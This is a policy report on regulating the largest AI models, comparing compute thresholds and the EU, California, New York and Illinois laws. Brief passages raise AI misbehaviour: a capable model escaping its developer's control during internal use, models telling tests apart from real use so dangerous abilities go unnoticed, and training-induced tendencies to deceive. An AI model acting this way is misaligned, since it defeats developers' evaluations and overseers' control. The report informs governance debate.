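# Regulating the largest AI models: scope, thresholds and enforcement against a few developers

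## Background: the models, the companies and the laws so far

Laws regulating the largest AI models place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The first rule to identify models by the amount of computation used to train them dates from October 2023. By the summer of 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted laws regulating the largest models. The duties fall mainly on a few companies and so far consist largely of writing plans for managing severe risks and reporting to the public and the authorities.

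### What a general-purpose model is

A general-purpose AI model, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) uses the term, can perform many different tasks and be built into a wide range of tools and services. American state laws use a near-synonym, "foundation model". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the California statute, defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A model is distinct from the products that use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The laws on frontier AI mostly place their duties on the model's developer.

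An early chapter of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with input from more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a large AI model. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, with a number, or "weight", for the strength of each connection. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and other data and has it predict, for instance, the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has a broad base of information and can handle material that was not in its training data. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

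In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on selected examples of the work they want from it. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Human raters can judge the answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them instead. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, although bigger pretraining runs still help. This trend is awkward for legislators because most of the laws select models by how much computation their training used.

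That amount is called training compute, and it is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed corresponds to FLOP per second, which measures how fast the chips work. People often confuse the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out FLOPs as operations per second. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold for each. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and computing clusters with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a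 little under twelve days.

Legislators care about training compute because it tracks ability, up to a point. As developers increase compute, along with data and network size, the model's prediction error falls smoothly and fairly predictably, following patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Specific abilities are harder to predict. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often the measure that matters, because a sum is either right or wrong. Either way, a regulator can use training compute to make a reasonable guess at a model's general ability, but a much poorer one at its dangers.

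### Who can build one

Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, compute and talent, according to Bengio and colleagues. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

The price of a single training run understates the barrier to entry. A company also has to pay for the experiments that come before the run and for serving the model to customers afterwards, and these cost more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that only about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute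 in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Very few firms can do this. Epoch AI tracks five of the leading developers and expresses their computing capacity at the end of 2025 as a number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip:

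| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges are wide enough that the order at the top is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Legislators therefore have a second small group of companies to consider, which partly overlaps with the developers.

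New AI capabilities do not stay with a few companies for long. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 there were over 30, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which also finds that US companies made more than half of known large-scale models and Chinese companies about a quarter. Other developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. On an Epoch AI measure of cybersecurity capability, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) in October 2026 matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier. A rule that binds only the few leading companies covers a new capability while it is still scarce, but does not cover everyone who will have it a year later.

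### The case for special rules, and the case against

Much of the argument for special rules is that if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, most of the victims are neither the developer nor its customers. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure, because a company that does not bear all the harm its product causes has too little incentive to spend on preventing it. Competition weakens this incentive further, since a company that delays a release for more testing can fall behind one that does not.

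The public evidence that AI models could help people make biological weapons is suggestive. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, though the tests did not demonstrate such help either. The evidence of danger in cybersecurity is firmer. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, though no law required it to. According to CSIS, Mythos could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

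Some risks also arise before anyone uses a model for a particular purpose. A thief can copy the weights. The developer can run the model internally, where no customer or outside regulator sees it, and researchers worry that a sufficiently capable model could escape its developer's control at that stage. After release, the same model may underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect them all at once. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to stop using a faulty model but cannot repair the model.

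Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and they have mostly been free to choose how much of this to publish. Outsiders cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars rebuilding a model to check. The leading companies also have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Disclosure rules can give outsiders more of this information, but only what the developer has found. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers can miss a dangerous ability too.

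The main objection to regulating models is that law should govern harmful uses rather than the technology. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used AI, and developers are already subject to contract law and negligence claims. On this view, a rule about models burdens many harmless uses to prevent a few harmful ones. California debated this objection in 2024 over Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced that February. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models.

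SB 1047 was demanding by later standards. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have faced new liability for "critical harms" and would have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely. Cloud companies would have had to monitor customers who trained large models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general. Critics feared that the shutdown rule would make it impossible to release open models and that the monitoring rule amounted to surveillance, but the legislature passed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

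Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to both the bill's threshold and its whole approach. He argued that the threshold covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A better threshold would answer that objection, but not his broader one. The bill took no account of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

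Rules about use work well when an identifiable organisation with something to lose, such as a lender or an employer, deploys the system. They do much less about an anonymous attacker or a model that causes trouble inside the company that built it, the cases that most worry supporters of frontier laws. Despite his objection, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that the state needed safety protocols with enforceable consequences.

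### The laws so far

US regulation of the largest AI models began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, their security measures for model weights and their safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). It did not require anyone to seek approval. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). State law now uses the 10^26 threshold.

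European legislators were already drafting a general AI law when ChatGPT appeared, and they had to revise it quickly to cover such models. They adopted the EU AI Act on 13 June 2024. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation and have a copyright policy, and it places heavier duties on providers of a top tier of "models with systemic risk".

After the veto, an expert report that Newsom had commissioned appeared in June 2025 and leaned towards transparency. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. The new law differs from SB 1047 mainly in imposing lighter duties, without the shutdown and cloud-monitoring rules. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations, although Newsom had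 criticised that sort of threshold. In the law's findings, as they appear in AGORA's copy, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but justifies the law on the ground that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or vast economic damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. That version closely follows California's law, as *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

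CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Illinois fits this pattern less well because it kept compulsory outside checks, which lawmakers in California and New York had considered and then removed. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported from the signing that supporters presented the law as a step towards a national standard built by the states. The Trump administration was then trying to displace state AI laws altogether.

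On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and a panel of 60 independent experts now advises the office.

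## Choosing what the rule attaches to: the model, the company, the use or the computing hardware

Before setting any threshold, a legislator has to decide whether the rule attaches to a trained model, the company that develops it, a particular use, or the hardware used for training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, describes this task as determining which entities must comply with which obligations. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns that if legislators treat AI as a single thing rather than a set of layers, any risk can seem to justify sweeping oversight.

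The choice makes little difference for a company that trains one large model and sells it straight away. It matters much more when the company keeps its best model to itself, or when another company changes a model and passes it on.

### Regulating each model

A model-based rule places duties on a developer for each model that meets some test, usually based on the amount of training compute. Medicines regulation is similar, with requirements for each drug rather than each manufacturer. A model's dangerous abilities are carried into every product that uses it, so it makes sense to deal with them once, in the model itself.

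It is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins because developers fine-tune models (train them further on a narrower set of examples), merge their weights, shrink them and connect them to other software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the same provider does to develop a model, starting with the large pretraining run, as part of the same model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

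Some dangers at an AI company lie outside the model, however broadly one defines it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give several examples. A company might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds a powerful model of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A skilled autonomous agent that lacks sensitive knowledge about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it might each be tolerable alone but dangerous together. A rule that applies to models one at a time would miss all of these dangers.

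### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company, which lawyers call entity-based regulation. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale University before becoming a White House adviser on AI, and he now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. A widely used AI model can become more dangerous after release because its safety depends on how well the developer keeps monitoring it and defending it against new attacks, whereas a drug already in pharmacies rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

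Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, released or not, and what tests it had run. It might also have to disclose major risky decisions between reports. Because the rule attaches to the company, nobody would need to settle whether an update counts as a new model. The same spending threshold could trigger much heavier duties, up to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how heavy the duties should be. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a version of the idea in which a self-regulatory organisation,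 like those in finance, would set rules that bind every frontier developer.

Some of the argument's premises are more secure than others, but the claim that much of the risk comes from the company as a whole is well supported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view and notes that even a model the company never releases can cause harm. It is not independent confirmation, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are both among its many authors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) offers more concrete support. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change company code or launch training runs. The danger then depends heavily on who has access to the model and which systems it can reach, both of which are matters of company practice.

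Ball and Ramakrishnan also assume that officials can track a company's spending more easily than the technical features of its models. That is probably right, but their sample wording counts only spending on models meant for "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so a regulator would still have to decide which models qualify. A company like Google, whose engineers and chips serve many purposes, would also have some freedom to decide which costs to count. Splitting the spending between subsidiaries is less of a worry, because banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt at evasion would be easy to notice.

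Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose making dangerous abilities the trigger for regulation, because companies would then have a reason not to look for them. The disclosure duty they suggest has a milder version of this flaw, because a company that does not look for dangerous abilities has none to disclose. Requiring companies to describe their tests helps, provided that someone competent reads the descriptions.

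Their weakest assumption is that the worst dangers will stay with the companies that spend the most. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier, and concede that their approach may not be enough if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons. They say they have no very good answer for that case. That could happen soon, since open-weight models are already only months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A company-based rule therefore seems better suited to spotting new dangers early than to containing them once they spread.

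### Regulating uses and hardware

A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues for this approach because regulators who look at the setting can match their scrutiny to the risk, whereas technical tests such as compute thresholds quickly go out of date. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating applications is broadly feasible and already under way, but that regulating frontier development faces much greater obstacles.

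Use-based rules can apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services. It also treated small steps towards a decision as decisions. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. This is a worst-case reading, and a tighter definition of "decision" would avoid it. Better drafting would not help with faults that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, because the model's users can seldom detect them.

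A hardware-based rule places duties on whoever runs the data centre. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this approach is appealing because governments can detect and measure computing power, and restrict access to advanced chips, far more easily than they can control data or algorithms. SB 1047's rule for cloud companies was of this kind and included customer identity checks much like those banks make. Executive Order 14110 also provided for US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

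A rule attached to computing hardware gives the regulator a source of information other than the developer. This works for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware, but less well for Google and Meta, which own a great deal of theirs. A customer can also split its work between several cloud providers or countries, as Ansari notes. The hardware operator also knows little about the model itself. It may be able to report that a customer ran a large training job in March, but not whether the resulting model can hack into a bank.

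Hardware may be more useful as a way to enforce other rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could make access to the latest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme for frontier models.

### What the enacted laws do

The EU AI Act regulates the providers of models. Under the European Commission guidelines, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. Company A is the provider if it commissions a model from company B and sells it, or if it uploads its model to a public repository that company C runs. A developer outside the EU can avoid the role by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider.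 The Act has separate rules for AI systems, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model may have duties for the product.

California's SB 53 combines a model test with a company test. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to train one. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeds a set amount. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

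Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risks or retaliate against whistleblowers. A large frontier developer must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and report to the state on internal use. Because a developer counts as large based on its revenue rather than its spending, a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet has only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

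A company falls under SB 53 because of its model, but many of the duties concern the company's conduct. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, for instance, and the company's internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this sort of mixture a sensible intermediate step. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests and adds registration. Kwon and Casper explain that a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The state therefore knows which companies to watch, but not which models they run internally.

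None of these laws places duties on cloud companies for their customers' training runs. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have bound developers, cluster operators and auditors. The Illinois law binds developers and auditors, and the California and New York laws bind only developers.

### When a second company modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further for their own purposes. Few small firms would do this if they had to take on all of the original developer's duties. But exempting these companies entirely would let them make a well-tested model far more dangerous without taking on any duties.

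Under the Commission's compromise, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission judges this mainly by how much compute the modification used relative to the original training. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full top-tier duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such heavy retraining would change the risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

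The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the compute test, and the test may not pick out the right ones. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers from DLA Piper report seeing institutions use a fairly small data set and far less compute than the test requires to rapidly change what an open-weight model could do. The guidelines call the test "indicative", so an institution that makes such a change might still count as a provider, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the test as decisive.

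SB 53 does not directly address companies that fine-tune somebody else's frontier model. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a company that does only light fine-tuning appears to fall outside the law. The original developer must publish its report when it makes the model available for modification, but it has no specific duty under the statute to monitor what others then do. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned models above a lower threshold and, according to CSIS, required developers to exercise control over derivatives of their models.

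### A powerful model that stays inside the company

Suppose that a large Californian company, which spends billions of dollars a year on AI research, trains a model well above every compute threshold. For nine months only its own staff use the model, to write code and run experiments. The company then releases a much smaller model, which it distilled from the larger one's outputs. The smaller model's own training compute is below the thresholds for the heaviest duties. In their pure forms, the four kinds of rule would apply as follows:

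| Rule attaches to | During training | During internal use | When the smaller model comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Notice to the regulator, if the law requires it before release | Nothing, unless the law covers internal use | Heavy duties only if the smaller model meets the test itself |
| The company | Regular reports, which began before this model | Regular reports that include the internal model | Disclosure of any release that adds serious risk, whatever the model's size |
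| The use | Nothing | Duties only for a regulated purpose, such as hiring | Duties for customers who put it to a regulated use |
| The hardware | Data-centre operator checks the customer and reports the run | Little or nothing | Nothing, if the training run was too small to report |

In California, the duties begin when a company starts the training run, which makes it a frontier developer. Its framework must cover the theft of unreleased model weights. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the top-tier threshold, which can happen before training ends. But a company is a provider only if it places the model on the market. Whether the Act covers purely internal use "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), although the Commission's guidelines do include models used in internal processes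 that are essential to a product or service for others.

During the nine months of internal use, SB 53 requires the company to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Its framework must also describe how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally", though Kwon and Casper note that the statute does not define "extensively". There may also be no clear moment of decision. Staff might assess the model in January, then retrain it daily and give it new tools throughout February, without the company ever considering any single change large enough to disclose. The public may learn nothing about the model, because the report on each model is due only when outsiders get access. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would do even less. Its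 ban on deploying non-compliant models would not cover this one, because it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody.

SB 53 has a larger gap in how it treats the smaller model. The law counts the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so the larger model's compute would probably count if the company had made the smaller model by trimming and retraining the larger one. But the statute has no provision for counting that compute when a model is distilled. The distilled model therefore appears not to be a frontier model, and the company could release it without a transparency report. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS suggests they probably realised that the clause would miss other techniques for producing small, powerful models.

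The Commission's guidelines can be read two ways on whether the top-tier duties for a large model also apply to a smaller one that the same provider distils from it. They mention distillation as one way a provider develops a model, and they treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, which suggests that the duties do apply. But they also let the provider leave the compute that trained the larger model out of the smaller one's total, though it must count the compute that generated unpublished training examples. On that calculation, the smaller model might be subject only to the basic documentation and copyright duties, unless the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

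A company-based rule avoids this puzzle because the company would have to disclose a risky release however it had made the model. The rule would help much less if the company published the smaller model's weights and a firm with a modest budget retrained that model into something more dangerous. That firm would spend too little to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, and would probably use too little compute to become a provider under the EU guidelines.

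## Setting the threshold: training compute, cost, revenue and capability

A rule for the largest models needs a test for which developers it covers. The test should pick out the models most likely to cause severe harm. Developers should be able to apply it early, ideally before training starts, because some duties concern how a company trains a model and guards its weights. Small firms should be able to confirm that they are not covered without hiring a lawyer. The test should also prevent large firms from avoiding the rule by relabelling costs or deliberately making a model score badly on capability evaluations.

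SB 53 contains a partial list of such criteria. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and favor ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The review is meant to keep the law focused on frontier models, but the criteria don't include how well a definition tracks risk. Those criteria suit training compute, which does well on almost everything except tracking risk, where it is mediocre.

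### Two ways to estimate training compute

An annex to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) describes one approach based on the model's architecture and another based on the hardware. The usual architecture-based formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. To predict one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

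6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer chooses both numbers when it plans the run, so it can do this calculation before training starts. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula should include only the parameters in use.

The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve (the utilisation) and the length of the run. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume 40% utilisation:

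20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about two weeks but take almost five months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Both examples fall between the two thresholds, so a model like Llama 3.1 is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not classed as a frontier model in California.

A cloud company could do most of the hardware calculation from its own billing records, without seeing the customer's model or data. But it would have to estimate utilisation, and a wrong guess could easily make the result wrong by half.

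A harder problem is deciding which computing to count. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, the total includes all computing meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pretraining. They point out that scaling laws describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and if fine-tuning counted, each would have to recalculate the total.

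These were good reasons in 2024. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, so a count that excludes it could miss much of what makes a model capable. The broader count seems safer, even though it means more bookkeeping.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute matters little, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but for a developer that expects to finish at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, what counts toward the total could determine whether the model is covered.

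### The tests in the legal texts

| Law or bill | Test | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Indicative |
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption, which the provider can contest |
| EU AI Act: modified model | Modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute | Indicative |
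| California SB 53 | Model: more than 10^26 operations. Large developer: also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Fixed definition, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two tests as California | Fixed definition, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tests as California | Fixed definition, in force from January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
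| Michigan HB 4668 | Developer's compute cost: at least $100 million over 12 months, and at least $5 million on one model | Bill introduced in 2025 |

The lowest EU threshold determines whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and then raised it to 10^23. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) explains that training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about this much compute. By the formula above, that amount of data would be about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines' eight reference models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so the threshold falls within their range.

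The 10^23 FLOP test for a general-purpose AI model is fairly straightforward, as a Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, but it does little to exempt small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which implies about $70,000 for 10^23. Many start-ups and university laboratories could afford that, though the duties at this level are light.

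The Act's top tier is defined by capability. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and 10^25 FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that they do. The provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. Heim and Koessler read the definition as covering whichever models are at the frontier at the time. If that is right, the provider of a model that only equals GPT-4, now more than three years old, might have a decent case for exemption.

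The one-third rule for modified models produces some odd results. A company that retrained Llama 3.1 would become a provider only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk for a new model. If the company cannot know or estimate the compute used for the original, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is instead one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that knows less about the model it is modifying can therefore face a test that is almost four times stricter.

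California's definitions are simpler. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" the developer makes to a preceding foundation model. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

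The words "integer or" close a small loophole. The EU threshold, read literally, would not count integer operations. Nearly all AI training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but that could change. The reference to intention matters more, because without it the duties would begin only when the total passed 10^26, perhaps months into training.

New York's original bill used the same compute and cost tests as SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. The Illinois General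 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, uses the same figures and counts later training in the same way, so a developer can do one calculation for all three states. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have another year before they must publish a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

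### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best way to decide which models deserve a regulator's attention, but a poor way to decide what developers must do to make them safe. Compute is only loosely related to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They still favour training compute for its practical advantages. Developers can calculate it cheaply and in advance, and cloud companies can help to verify it without learning trade secrets. It rises with cost, so a high threshold leaves out most small firms. It is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test without giving up much of its real ability, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

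Other fields also use crude filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks it creates. In both cases the threshold only determines what gets a closer look. Heim and Koessler conclude that cheap, easily reversed duties can rest on a crude measure, while expensive ones need a better measure. For example, a company might have to protect a new model's weights heavily at first, then be allowed to relax that protection if tests showed the model to be harmless.

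The EU's presumption fits this advice fairly well, but the state laws have no second stage. They treat a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations as a frontier model even if it turns out to be useless, and never count a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25. Including a useless model does little harm, because the duties are mostly to plan and report. Missing a dangerous one is more serious, since the state has no power to designate a model below the threshold.

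The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who at the time headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker bases much of the argument on small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data and better training techniques. Hooker also argues that letting a trained model compute for longer can change its risk without adding any training compute.

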